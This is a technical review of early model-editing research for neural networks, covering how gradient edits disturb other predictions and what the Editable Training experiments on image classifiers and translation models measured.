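# Correcting specific errors of trained neural networks, 2019 to 2021, and what language-model editing inherited

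## Why correcting one mistake of a trained network disturbs others

Model editing, or knowledge editing, aims to correct a chosen prediction or fact in a trained neural network without retraining it from scratch or changing the rest of its behaviour. An editor is the procedure that takes a model and a desired correction and returns the corrected model. *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (Mazzia, Pedrani and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to *Editable Neural Networks* (Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues, 2020), from the Russian internet company Yandex and the Higher School of Economics. The 2020 paper gives two examples of why a single error can matter. A self-driving car that misreads an image can kill a pedestrian, and Facebook's automatic translation once turned "good morning" into "attack them", after which police arrested the man who had posted it.

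### What a gradient step does

A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of categories. In the usual design, described in a *Nature* review of deep learning by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), a neural network computes a score for each category and picks the category with the highest score. The scores depend on the network's weights, adjustable numbers that the review compares to knobs. A typical network of that time had hundreds of millions of weights.

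During training, the network receives images with known labels, and a formula called the loss measures how far its scores are from the desired ones. The gradient of the loss lists, for every weight, how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight grew by a tiny amount. A gradient step moves all the weights a little in the direction opposite to the gradient. Training repeats this on small batches of examples until the average loss stops falling, and the developers then evaluate the network on a test set, which contains examples not used in training. Language models learn in much the same way, with the possible words as categories and the surrounding or preceding text as input.

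Sinitsin and colleagues point out that in most network designs, the prediction for a single input depends on all the weights. This procedure does not reserve some weights for cats and others for trucks. *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models* (Zhu, Rawat and colleagues, 2020) describes the same situation in language models, where each fact is spread over many weights and each weight affects many facts.

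A classifier with two weights can show the problem. Its score is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, a positive score means "cat", and the weights start at 1 and −1. The input (1, 2) is a cat but scores −1. The gradient of the score with respect to the weights is the input itself, so a corrective step adds a multiple of (1, 2) to the weights. With a multiple of 0.4, the weights become 1.4 and −0.2, and the cat scores +1. But the input (1, 3), which is not a cat and correctly scored −2 before the step, now scores +0.8 and is misclassified. A third input, (2, −1), scores 3 both before and after the step.

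### How far the disturbance reaches

Whether an input suffers like (1, 3) or escapes like (2, −1) follows from a short calculation. He and Su (2019), in *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks*, asked how a gradient step on one input $x$ moves the output $f$ for another input $x'$. If the step changes the weights from $w$ to $w^+$ and is small, then approximately

$$f(x', w^{+}) - f(x', w) \approx -\eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial f} \left\langle \frac{\partial f(x', w)}{\partial w}, \frac{\partial f(x, w)}{\partial w} \right\rangle$$

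Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $\partial L/\partial f$ is the rate at which the loss changes with the output at $x$. Neither depends on $x'$. The last factor is the inner product of the two gradients, which is found by multiplying them weight by weight and adding the results. It is large when both outputs depend on the same weights in the same way, and zero when they depend on different weights or when the products cancel. In the toy example it is 7 for (1, 3) and 0 for (2, −1).

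Correcting the toy classifier moved its output at (1, 3) by 2.8, more than the 2 by which the output at the corrected input moved. The classifier is linear, and He and Su found that ordinary neural networks are disturbed less. They analysed a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and output zero otherwise. With random weights, and under some further conditions, the relative disturbance at $x'$ equals that of a linear model multiplied by the fraction of the hidden units active on $x$ that are also active on $x'$, so a correction at $x$ has little effect on inputs that activate mostly different units.

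On two artificial data sets, He and Su compared the distance between two points with the relative change in prediction that a training step on one caused at the other. For ReLU networks the correlations were −0.97 and −0.92, so the disturbance fell steadily with distance. For linear networks of the same size they were −0.48 and −0.14. He and Su also trained networks to tell mammals from vehicles and recorded how much a step on each mammal changed the predictions for the others. These records alone were enough to sort the mammals into cats and dogs, although the training labels did not distinguish them.

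So correcting the label of a dog image does little harm to predictions on trucks and rather more to predictions on other dogs. Sinitsin and colleagues saw this in their own edits. When they changed the label that a network without special preparation gave to one image, the most damage was to images from that image's original class. The overlap can't simply be removed, because a correction reaches a second photograph of the same object, or a rewording of the same question, through the same weights that spread the damage.

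The calculation also applies to large language models, with complications. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on how training on one example affects others, expresses the change in a prediction as a product of three terms. One is again the similarity of the two inputs as measured by the model's gradients, which stayed fairly stable through training in an experiment on handwritten digits. Another gives the strength and direction of the push. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the formula to language models that refuse harmless requests. Each word a language model produces depends on the earlier ones, so its analysis covers only the first word or word-piece of the answer. In both kinds of network, the formula approximates the effect of one small step, and an edit may need several.

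### Retraining, lookup tables and fine-tuning

Sinitsin and colleagues named two workarounds in common use in 2019. One is to expand the original data with examples that account for the mistake and retrain the network from scratch. This works, but each round of corrections requires a full training run. Zhu and colleagues add that, for language models, somebody has to find and change every passage that supports the old fact in a huge mass of unstructured text. Even then, the retrained model will probably get the new fact right only about as often as it gets facts right in general, which may not be very often.

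The other workaround is a lookup table, a list of exceptions that overrides the model's output for the inputs it contains. It takes little compute and leaves all other outputs unchanged, but it fails once the input changes slightly, since a photograph from another angle or a paraphrased question is not in the list.

Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further, usually on a small set of examples, which here would be the corrections. When Zhu and colleagues tried this on language models with no other safeguard, accuracy was high on the changed facts but fell almost to zero on all others. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) report in *Fast Model Editing at Scale* that a model fine-tuned on a single example tends to overfit, which disturbs unrelated answers and still leaves the model failing on rewordings of the corrected question. They found that training on the original data alongside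 the correction protects the unrelated answers better, but the rewordings still fail, and the editor must keep the whole training set at hand.

A network that trains on new data can lose earlier abilities, a problem known since the late 1980s as catastrophic forgetting. In 1989 McCloskey and Cohen taught a small network the single-digit sums that involve a one, and then the sums that involve a two. After one round of training on the second set, it could no longer answer the first set properly. Much of the later research on forgetting concerns networks that learn one task after another. Editing stays within a single task, but a new fact may contradict one that the model has already learned, which Zhu and colleagues regard as a new difficulty for existing remedies for forgetting.

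### One input, one fact, one subgroup

The repairs of 2019 to 2021 were aimed at errors of quite different extent, and success meant something different for each.

The narrowest is a single misclassified input. Sinitsin and colleagues write the desired correction as a constraint on the edited weights $\hat\theta$:

$$\max_{y} \log p(y \mid x, \hat\theta) - \log p(y_{\mathrm{ref}} \mid x, \hat\theta) \le 0$$

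Here $y_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the label the input $x$ should have. The constraint holds when no other label is more probable, so the edit succeeds even if the desired label is only slightly more probable than the next. The network's predictions on a control set of unrelated inputs must stay unchanged. The same definition applies to translation, with the desired sentence replacing the label and a list of rival translations replacing the other labels.

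A stored fact is a wider target, because people can ask for it in many ways. The model may have had it wrong from the start. De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, show a question-answering model that gave "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia, and change the answer to Windhoek. Or the world may have moved on. A model that has memorised Eliud Kipchoge as holder of the marathon world record needs a correction when somebody runs faster. Zhu and colleagues treat a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, for example Della Pia Glacier, continent, Antarctica. They replace the object, say with Asia, fine-tune on one wording of the question and test on another. Success is accuracy on the changed facts in the test wording. The model must also keep its accuracy on all the facts that nobody asked to change, and their overall score is the plain average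 of the two accuracies. (The new "facts" in such tests are often false. Their purpose is to show whether the change took hold.)

In the third case, the classifier fails on a whole subgroup, meaning a part of a class that shares a feature irrelevant to the label, though it may do well on the class overall. *Model Patching* (Goel, Gu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of skin-cancer photographs, some of which show coloured bandages. A classifier with ordinary training associates the bandages with benign lesions, so it may classify a malignant lesion next to a bandage as benign. Correcting the prediction for one such photograph would achieve little. Success means higher worst-subgroup accuracy, which is accuracy on the subgroup where the classifier does worst, and a smaller gap between the best and worst subgroups of each class. If a bird classifier recognises 95 percent of waterbirds photographed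 on water and 70 percent of those photographed on land, worst-subgroup accuracy for that class is 70 percent and the gap is 25 points. Accuracy over all images should not fall, but individual predictions may change freely, and many of those for the failing subgroup must change.

### Terms for judging an edit

Most of the vocabulary comes from work on the two narrower kinds of error. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate three of the terms with a model that still names Theresa May as British prime minister after Boris Johnson has taken office. Reliability is whether the edited model gives the desired output on the corrected input, so that it now answers "Boris Johnson" to "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" Generality is whether the correction holds for equivalent inputs, such as "Who is the UK PM?" Locality is how little the edit changes the model's behaviour on unrelated inputs, such as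 a question about which team Messi plays for. A lookup table is perfectly reliable and local but has no generality. Sinitsin and colleagues also require efficiency, meaning low running time and memory use. Mazzia and colleagues find that academic papers tend to neglect this requirement.

Drawdown measures an edit's side effects as the change it causes in test error or another aggregate score. If test error goes from 6 to 8 percent, the drawdown is 2 percentage points. Sinitsin and colleagues use this absolute form, while Mazzia and colleagues define drawdown as the share of the original accuracy lost. Under the second definition, drawdown is about 2.1 percent when accuracy falls from 94 to 92 percent, but 5 percent when it falls from 40 to 38. Figures from different papers are therefore not always comparable. Drawdown can also miss changed answers, because newly wrong answers and newly correct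 ones can cancel out in the aggregate score.

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and is zero when they are equal. For the original model's probabilities $p$ and the edited model's probabilities $q$ it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{y} p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

Suppose an unrelated edit changes a model's probabilities for two possible answers from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4. The top answer stays the same, so test error does not change, but the KL divergence is about 0.23 (with natural logarithms). Because it detects such changes, KL divergence is a useful measure of locality, and several editing methods use it as a penalty or a limit in their own training.

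The terms vary between papers. De Cao and colleagues use "generality" for the ability to edit a model that had no special preparation, include the preservation of other facts in "reliability", and call the transfer to paraphrases "consistency". According to Mazzia and colleagues, reliability is also called "efficacy", and locality is also called "specificity".

### The works in order

The abstract by Sinitsin and colleagues was public by 8 October 2019, and the paper appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2020. Its method, Editable Training, prepares a network in advance so that later gradient edits are quick and local. Constrained fine-tuning, from 2020, keeps every weight within a fixed distance of its old value, and was applied to BERT-type language models but not to image classifiers. KnowledgeEditor and MEND each train a separate network to compute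 the weight change for a requested correction. Despite its name, model patching retrains the classifier on images translated from one subgroup to another, so it is not an edit in the sense used for the other four methods.

| Method | Date | Tested on | Error it targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editable Training (Sinitsin and colleagues) | Submitted 2019, ICLR 2020 | Images, and German–English translation | One wrong output |
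| Model patching (Goel and colleagues) | August 2020 | Images | A failing subgroup |
| Constrained fine-tuning (Zhu and colleagues) | December 2020 | Text | Stored facts |
| KnowledgeEditor (De Cao and colleagues) | April 2021 | Text | One stored fact |
| MEND (Mitchell and colleagues) | October 2021 | Text | One wrong or outdated output |

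## Correcting a prediction with a few gradient steps

Sinitsin and colleagues write the editor as a function of a trained network's weights $\theta$ and a constraint $l_e$, which the new weights $\hat\theta$ must satisfy:

$$\hat\theta = \mathrm{Edit}(\theta, l_e), \qquad l_e(\hat\theta) \le 0$$

For a classifier, $l_e$ is the difference in log-probability described earlier, between the most probable class and the wanted one. The most probable class is chosen from all classes, including the wanted one, so $l_e$ can't be negative, and a successful edit brings it to zero. A classifier usually computes its probabilities by exponentiating the scores and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. This sum is the same for every class and cancels in the subtraction, so $l_e$ is the difference between the two classes' scores. If a photograph of a cat gets its highest score, 5, for "frog" and 3 for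 "cat", $l_e$ is 2.

This definition leaves open how the editor finds the new weights. The simplest way is gradient descent, with steps of size $\alpha$ and at most $k$ of them:

$$\mathrm{Edit}^{k}_{\alpha}(\theta, l_e) = \begin{cases} \theta & \text{if } l_e(\theta) \le 0 \text{ or } k = 0 \\ \mathrm{Edit}^{k-1}_{\alpha}\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta l_e(\theta),\; l_e\big) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

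The editor first computes $l_e$ with the current weights. If the constraint already holds, it returns the weights unchanged. Otherwise it takes one step against the gradient of $l_e$, which narrows the gap between the leading class and the wanted one, and checks again. If the prediction is still wrong after $k$ steps, it stops and returns the current weights. So this editor does not guarantee reliability, and researchers have to measure how often it succeeds.

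The stopping rule keeps the edit small, because the editor stops as soon as the wanted class scores as high as any other. Later work often continues training past that point. In *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024) corrected image classifiers that use the Transformer, the architecture of most language models. Their editing runs stopped after 100 steps or when the loss fell below 0.01, which means a probability of about 99 percent for the wanted class.

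### A worked example

Take a linear score with weights $w = (1, -1)$, where a positive score means class A and any other score means class B. The input (2, 1) scores 1, so the classifier puts it in A, but it should be in B. The score is how far A is ahead of B, so it plays the role of $l_e$, and its gradient is again the input itself. One step of size 0.25 gives

$$w = (1, -1) - 0.25 \cdot (2, 1) = (0.5, -1.25)$$

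The new score is −0.25, and the editor stops. With a step size of 0.1, the score would fall to 0.5 and then to 0, so the correction would take two steps, and an editor with $k = 1$ would fail.

For any other input $x'$, the score after a step on $x$ is

$$(w - \alpha x) \cdot x' = w \cdot x' - \alpha \, (x \cdot x')$$

The score therefore falls by the step size times the dot product of the two inputs. This is the linear case of He and Su's formula.

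| Input | Dot product with (2, 1) | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 5 | 1 | −0.25 |
| (1.5, 1) | 4 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| (−1, 2) | 0 | −3 | −3 |

The edit also changes the predicted class of the nearby input (1.5, 1) from A to B. Any step large enough to correct (2, 1) has this effect, since the correction needs a step size of at least 0.2 and (1.5, 1) changes class at any step size from 0.125 upwards. If the true label of (1.5, 1) is B, the edit has usefully generalized by correcting a second mistake, but if it is A, the edit has introduced a new mistake. The constraint doesn't distinguish these cases because it involves only (2, 1).

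The same problem arises with real images. The test set of Yang and colleagues includes photographs of volleyball that a classifier took for basketball. An edit that corrects one of them should also correct the others, without changing the predictions for real basketball photographs. Most of the editors they compared corrected the chosen image nearly every time, but high generality and high locality were hard to achieve at the same time. To measure locality, Yang and colleagues picked 2,071 images that the original classifier had found ambiguous, because most ordinary test images are too far from the boundary between classes to reveal much. In the toy example, a change that flips the class of an input with a score of 0.5 would not flip the class of an input with a score of 3.

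Other weight changes would also have corrected (2, 1). Adding (−2.5, 3.75) to the original weights gives the same score of −0.25 there and leaves the score at (1.5, 1) at 0.5, but it changes the score at (−1, 2) from −3 to 7. In a network with millions of weights, a great many changes satisfy the constraint, and the update rule determines which one the editor finds.

### Six update rules on an ordinary network

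Sinitsin and colleagues compared six such rules on a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, that they had not prepared for editing. They had trained it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and its test error was 6.3 percent. For each of 1,000 edits, they took a test image, gave it a label drawn at random from the ten, and edited a fresh copy of the network. They then measured the error on all 10,000 test images.

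Because the labels are random, most of these edits teach the network a mistake. About one label in ten will match the existing prediction by chance and need no edit. If the network learns to call one ship a truck and then does the same with similar ships, its test error rises. So drawdown in this experiment partly reflects edits spreading to similar images, which would count as generality if the new labels were true.

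Plain gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a fixed step size. Scaled gradient descent also divides it by the length of the first gradient. RProp uses only the sign of each weight's gradient, so every weight moves by the same amount. RMSProp divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent magnitude. Momentum adds up gradients from earlier steps, and Adam combines this with the scaling in RMSProp. For every rule, Sinitsin and colleagues tuned the step size, the other settings and the choice of layers to get the lowest drawdown while requiring at least 95 percent of edits to succeed within ten steps.

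| Update rule | Drawdown (percentage points) | Success rate | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSProp | 1.77 | 100% | 3.11 |
| RProp | 1.99 | 100% | 2.99 |
| Momentum | 2.42 | 96.0% | 5.60 |
| Scaled gradient descent | 2.81 | 99.1% | 3.91 |
| Plain gradient descent | 3.8 | 98.8% | 3.54 |
| Adam | 19.4 | 100% | 3.86 |

A drawdown of 3.8 percentage points on 10,000 images means about 380 extra errors for one changed label. With RMSProp the number is about 177, and with Adam it is about 1,940.

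RMSProp and RProp give similar results, probably because their first updates are nearly the same and an edit takes only about three steps. At the first step, RMSProp's running average contains only the current gradient, so dividing by it leaves little more than the gradient's sign, which is all RProp uses.

Sinitsin and colleagues attribute the poor performance of Momentum and Adam to the small number of steps, which is too few for the accumulated gradients to become useful. To make Adam accumulate gradients at all, they had to keep $\beta_1$, the setting that controls the influence of past gradients, at 0.1 or more. Without that limit, tuning set $\beta_1$ to zero, which turns Adam into RMSProp.

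This explanation is plausible for Momentum, which needed the most steps and failed most often, although its drawdown was lower than plain gradient descent's. It is less convincing for Adam. At $\beta_1 = 0.1$, about nine tenths of the update comes from the current gradient, so Adam should behave much like RMSProp, but its drawdown was eleven times as high. The paper also describes Adam as having a "smaller gain" over plain gradient descent, but its table shows a drawdown five times worse. The figure of 19.4 is therefore weak evidence about Adam in general.

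### Other networks and other rankings

The ranking was different for language models. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) describes a similar search on models with 125 and 139 million weights. For each of four data sets, the researchers tried RMSProp, plain gradient descent and AdamW (a common variant of Adam), with limits of 5, 10 and 100 steps, and scored each combination on success and side effects. Plain gradient descent came first on three data sets and AdamW on the fourth, whereas RMSProp had been the best rule on CIFAR-10. On two of the data sets, the best step size for gradient descent was the largest one tried, and it also harmed accuracy on other data less than the smaller step sizes did.

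Side effects varied considerably with the task. On true-or-false claims, every edit succeeded and 98.8 percent of other predictions stayed the same. When the model had to complete facts about people, such as a place of birth, 98 percent of edits succeeded but only 59 percent of other predictions stayed the same. The form of the answer probably explains part of this difference, since a prediction has fewer ways to change when the model chooses between two answers than when it writes out a name.

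In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) give a possible reason why no rule is best everywhere. They trained the small language model GPT-2 once with AdamW and once with Muon, a newer optimiser, then fine-tuned both versions on mathematics, instructions and code. For the same gain on the new task, each version lost the least general ability when it was fine-tuned with the optimiser originally used to train it. Plain gradient descent also learned the new tasks reasonably well, but caused much more forgetting.

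Their argument starts from the fact that a trained network is near a minimum of its loss on the old data. The gradient of that loss is then close to zero, and a weight change $\Delta\theta$ raises the loss by approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, \Delta\theta^{\top} H \, \Delta\theta$$

where the matrix $H$ describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Two weight changes of the same length can therefore do very different amounts of harm. Liu and colleagues argue that the optimiser used in training shapes this curvature, and that its own updates fit the result best.

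Sinitsin and colleagues trained their ResNet-18 with Adam, which Liu and colleagues treat as a variant of sign-based gradient descent. That would fit the good results of RProp and RMSProp. But Adam itself did worst on CIFAR-10. Plain gradient descent also suited three of the four data sets in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, even though the language models had been trained on their tasks with AdamW. Three steps on a single image are very different from fine-tuning on a whole data set, so the theory may not apply here.

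The effect of gradient steps also depends on the type of network. *Editable Graph Neural Network for Node Classifications* (2023) reports tests on graph neural networks, which classify linked items, such as papers that cite one another. Plain gradient descent easily corrected the chosen item, but accuracy on unrelated items fell sharply.

### Which layers to edit, and which images suffer

A ResNet-18 has an initial layer, four successive chains of blocks and a final layer that computes the scores. Sinitsin and colleagues edited either the whole network or a single chain, freezing all other weights. The table gives the drawdown in percentage points.

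| Weights edited | Plain gradient descent | RMSProp |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 3.8 | 2.29 |
| First chain | 18.3 | 22.8 |
| Second chain | 7.7 | 1.85 |
| Third chain | 5.3 | 1.77 |
| Fourth chain | 4.76 | 1.99 |

Editing the first chain did severe damage under both rules. The early layers of an image network mostly detect edges and other simple features that all classes share, and every later layer depends on their output, so changing them probably affects almost every image. RMSProp performed about equally well on the other three chains. Plain gradient descent did best when it edited the whole network, so part of its deficit in the comparison of update rules comes from the choice of layers. When both rules edited the whole network, plain gradient descent scored 3.8 and RMSProp 2.29, rather than the 1.77 used for RMSProp in that comparison. Editing a Transformer involves a similar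 choice of layers.

The constraint also suggests why the edited image's original class suffers most. To change a prediction from "ship" to "truck", the editor has to lower the "ship" score relative to the "truck" score, and the same shift reaches other images with similar features. This pushes other ships towards the wrong answer and, if anything, makes errors on trucks less likely.

He and Su found a similar pattern in ResNet-152, a much deeper network. After a single gradient step on a photograph of a tabby cat, the prediction for a tiger cat changed by a KL divergence of 0.03, and the prediction for a warplane by only 0.002. Yet the warplane photograph was closer to the tabby photograph in pixel values than the tiger cat photograph was, so the relevant similarity lies in the features the network has learned. When He and Su repeated the step with 50 different tabby cats and measured the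 effect on 25 tiger cats and 25 warplanes, the predictions for tiger cats again changed significantly more.

Sinitsin and colleagues also compared the edited networks with one another. For each network, they measured the KL divergence between its predictions before and after the edit on each of 10,000 test images. They plotted the networks so that those with similar divergences across the images lay close together. Edits to images of the same original class landed near each other, so relabelling one ship disturbs much the same predictions as relabelling another.

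## Training a network in advance so that it can be edited

The ResNet-18 in those experiments had been trained only to classify images. Editable Training keeps the gradient editor but trains the network differently. During training, Sinitsin and colleagues make practice edits and adjust the network's weights so that such edits succeed without changing other predictions.

Editable Training is a form of meta-learning, which means training a model so that it later learns well from little data. Mazzia and colleagues call it the first use of meta-learning for editing. It builds on model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), a 2017 technique by Finn, Abbeel and Levine for finding starting weights from which a few gradient steps give good results on a new task. Unlike MAML, Editable Training also requires the network to perform well before any edit.

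### A trial edit in every batch

On CIFAR-10, each training batch comes with one requested correction: a training image paired with a label drawn at random from the ten classes, which is therefore usually wrong. Starting from the current weights, the training procedure runs the gradient editor for up to ten steps to produce a temporary edited network. It then checks whether the edit worked and what else it changed, uses the results to update the original weights, and discards the temporary ones.

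The quantity that training minimises has three parts:

$$\mathrm{Obj}(\theta, l_e) = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{base}}(\theta) + c_{\mathrm{edit}}\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{edit}}(\theta) + c_{\mathrm{loc}}\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{loc}}(\theta)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{edit}}(\theta) = \max\big(0,\; l_e(\mathrm{Edit}^k_\alpha(\theta, l_e))\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{loc}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y \mid x, \theta) \,\|\, p(y \mid x, \mathrm{Edit}^k_\alpha(\theta, l_e))\big)$$

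The base loss $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{base}}$ is the ordinary training loss of the unedited network, and keeps it accurate.

The edit loss $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{edit}}$ is the gap that remains between the leading class and the wanted class when the editor stops. It is zero after a successful edit, so only failures contribute. An edit that succeeds at the tenth step has the same loss as one that succeeds at the first, so this term does not reward faster edits within the step limit.

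The locality loss $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{loc}}$ is the average KL divergence, over ordinary inputs, between the network's predictions before and after the trial edit. Because it uses the earlier predictions rather than the true labels as its reference, it also penalizes an edit that happens to correct other mistakes. No term rewards generality, for example by testing the edited network on a second photograph of the same object.

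If the coefficients $c_{\mathrm{edit}}$ and $c_{\mathrm{loc}}$ are both large, edits improve but the network loses some of its ordinary accuracy. Training also adjusts the editor's own settings, such as the step size $\alpha$.

### Why second-order gradients appear

To update the original weights, the training procedure has to know how the result of the edit depends on them. For an edit of one step, $\hat\theta = \theta - \alpha \nabla l_e(\theta)$, the chain rule gives the gradient of a loss $\mathcal{L}$ on the edited network as

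$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathcal{L}(\hat\theta) = \big(I - \alpha \nabla^2 l_e(\theta)\big)\, \nabla \mathcal{L}(\hat\theta)$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\nabla^2 l_e$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the editing gradient would change if the original weights were slightly different. Including this matrix allows training to move the weights to a place where the editing gradient points in a less harmful direction, instead of treating the direction of the edit as fixed. An edit of several steps adds one such factor per step.

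For a network with ten million weights, the matrix would have a hundred trillion entries. Software therefore computes only the matrix's product with a vector, without writing the matrix out, but it must keep the intermediate results of every editing step in memory until the backward pass ends.

The linear classifier from the worked example would gain little from such training. Its editing gradient is the input itself, whatever the weights, so the second derivatives are zero and training cannot change how far a step on one input moves the score at another. In a deep network, the gradient depends on features that the earlier layers compute. Training can change these features so that the gradients for unrelated inputs have a small inner product. By He and Su's formula, an edit on one input then has little effect on the output for the other.

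### CIFAR-10: half the damage at the same accuracy

Sinitsin and colleagues trained the same ResNet-18 with and without the two extra terms, and again tested each network on 1,000 separate edits with random labels.

| Training | Update rule | Weights edited | Test error before editing | Drawdown (points) | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Gradient descent | All | 6.3% | 3.8 | 3.54 |
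| Ordinary | RMSProp | Third chain | 6.3% | 1.77 | 3.11 |
| Editable, $c_{\mathrm{loc}}$ = 0.01 | Gradient descent | All | 6.34% | 1.42 | 3.39 |
| Editable, $c_{\mathrm{loc}}$ = 0.01 | Gradient descent | Third chain | 6.28% | 1.44 | 2.82 |
| Editable, $c_{\mathrm{loc}}$ = 0.01 | RMSProp | Third chain | 6.31% | 0.86 | 4.13 |
| Editable, $c_{\mathrm{loc}}$ = 0.1 | RMSProp | Third chain | 7.19% | 0.65 | 4.76 |

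With RMSProp, preparation reduced the number of extra errors caused by an average edit from about 177 to 86 and barely changed test error before editing. Every edit of a prepared network succeeded. With RMSProp, edits took about one more step than they did without preparation, which is consistent with an edit loss that doesn't reward speed. Three other approaches (a penalty on moving important weights, a nearest-neighbour classifier and an added condition vector) increased test error by 1.05 to 1.24 points at best.

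The last row of the table shows a poor tradeoff. Raising the locality weight tenfold prevents another 21 errors per edit, but the network makes 88 more errors before any edits. If the drawdowns of successive edits simply added up, this network would make fewer errors than the one with the lower weight only after five edits.

Editing only the third chain worked about as well as editing the whole network, and it shortened training because each trial edit involved fewer weights. Training still took about 2.5 times as long as usual.

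Preparation also changed the pattern of damage from an edit. The pattern now depended on both the image's original class and its new label, rather than on the original class alone. Sinitsin and colleagues suggest that the prepared network has learned features that let an edit do less harm to other images of the original class.

### ImageNet: most of the gain needs an extra layer

To avoid repeating weeks of training, Sinitsin and colleagues started from finished networks for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and fine-tuned them with Editable Training. They used the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned networks' predictions as the base loss, which penalized changes in the network's behavior while training made it easier to edit.

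They tried this on ResNet-18 and on the deeper DenseNet-169. In each network, the editor could change either the existing third chain or an extra block of layers they added near the end. They again assigned random labels in the edits, and they measured drawdown on 50,000 images.

| Preparation | Weights edited | ResNet-18: error before editing | ResNet-18: drawdown | DenseNet-169: error before editing | DenseNet-169: drawdown |
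|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Third chain | 30.95% | 3.89 | 25.49% | 5.20 |
| None | Extra block | 30.95% | 9.18 | 25.47% | 9.05 |
| Distillation only | Extra block | 30.75% | 2.80 | 24.33% | 1.67 |
| Editable Training | Third chain | 30.53% | 3.78 | 24.32% | 4.47 |
| Editable Training | Extra block | 30.61% | 0.57 | 24.38% | 0.96 |

The distillation row is a fairer baseline for Editable Training than the second row, whose extra block contains untrained random weights. Distillation trains one network to imitate the output probabilities of another, as the base loss does. The third row therefore has the same extra block and imitation training as Editable Training, and lacks only the edit and locality terms. Against this baseline, Editable Training lowers drawdown on ResNet-18 from 2.80 to 0.57 points, a factor of about five, compared with sixteen against the second row. On DenseNet-169,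 it lowers drawdown from 1.67 to 0.96, a factor of less than two, and imitation training alone accounts for most of the fall from 9.05.

Without the extra block, the training helped little on ImageNet. On ResNet-18, drawdown from editing the existing chain fell only from 3.89 to 3.78 points. On DenseNet-169 it fell from 5.20 to 4.47, but the comparison has no distilled network edited in the same place, so imitation may explain even this gain. On CIFAR-10, the training had halved drawdown with the same choice of layers. One likely reason is that the CIFAR-10 network learned its features together with the edits from the start, whereas the ImageNet fine-tuning changed existing layers with a learning rate a hundred times lower than that of the new block. The result supports adding a layer made for edits more than reshaping the layers a network already has.

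Fine-tuning a network of this size took less than 48 hours on a single GeForce 1080 Ti, a gaming graphics card, and one edit took less than 150 milliseconds. Drawdown was lower with every kind of preparation when the edits corrected real misclassifications instead of assigning random labels.

### Translation and small language models

The same objective applies to any model with a differentiable loss. Sinitsin and colleagues trained a Transformer to translate German into English. For each trial edit, a second model with ordinary training supplied the desired translation and the 32 alternatives it had to rank above. The editor changed only the last layer of the decoder, which generates the English sentence. They measured translation quality in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how much a translation overlaps with a human translator's.

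An edit lowered the ordinary model's BLEU score by 0.76 points on average and the prepared model's by 0.35. Before editing, their scores were nearly the same, at 34.77 and 34.80. With a step size about a third as large, the prepared model's drop shrank to 0.17 points, but an edit took 5.5 steps instead of 3.07. There is no figure for the ordinary model at the smaller step size. Smaller steps overshoot less, so some of the improvement from 0.35 to 0.17 might have appeared without any preparation.

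Mitchell and colleagues later re-implemented Editable Training for three language models with 82 to 139 million weights. On fact-checking and question answering, the edited models gave the desired answer 99 percent of the time, for both original and reworded inputs combined, and lost at most 0.3 percentage points of accuracy on other inputs. The third model had to continue passages of text in a prescribed way, and its success rate was 93 percent, compared with 29 percent for plain fine-tuning. The method therefore worked on text as well as images, but it needed too much memory for the researchers to run it on models with 2.7 billion weights or more.

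### A model that changes before anyone edits it

The main objection to Editable Training, raised by Mitchell and colleagues, is that the model needs further training to become editable, which may change its predictions before anyone has asked for a correction. This matters most to developers who have already tested and released a model and want to change one answer, because the extra training may also change others. To limit these changes, training keeps a copy of the original model and penalises disagreement with it, which takes more memory. Mazzia and colleagues regard the extra training as a critical drawback for large models.

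Sinitsin and colleagues reply that neural networks usually have more weights than their task requires, so they can become editable and still perform the original task. In their experiments, small enough coefficients improved edits without harming the main objective.

The toy classifier shows how spare capacity could help. Its correction at (2, 1) also flipped the class of the nearby point (1.5, 1). Suppose it has one more hidden unit, which outputs $x_1 + x_2 - 2.5$ when this is positive and zero otherwise. The unit's weight in the final score starts at zero, so adding it changes no predictions. It outputs 0.5 for (2, 1) and zero for both (1.5, 1) and (−1, 2). If the editor may change only this unit's weight and sets it to −2.5, the score at (2, 1) falls from 1 to −0.25, and the other two scores do not change. Inputs further out, such as (3, 1), still change class. A real network would need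 many such units, because nobody knows in advance which inputs it will get wrong.

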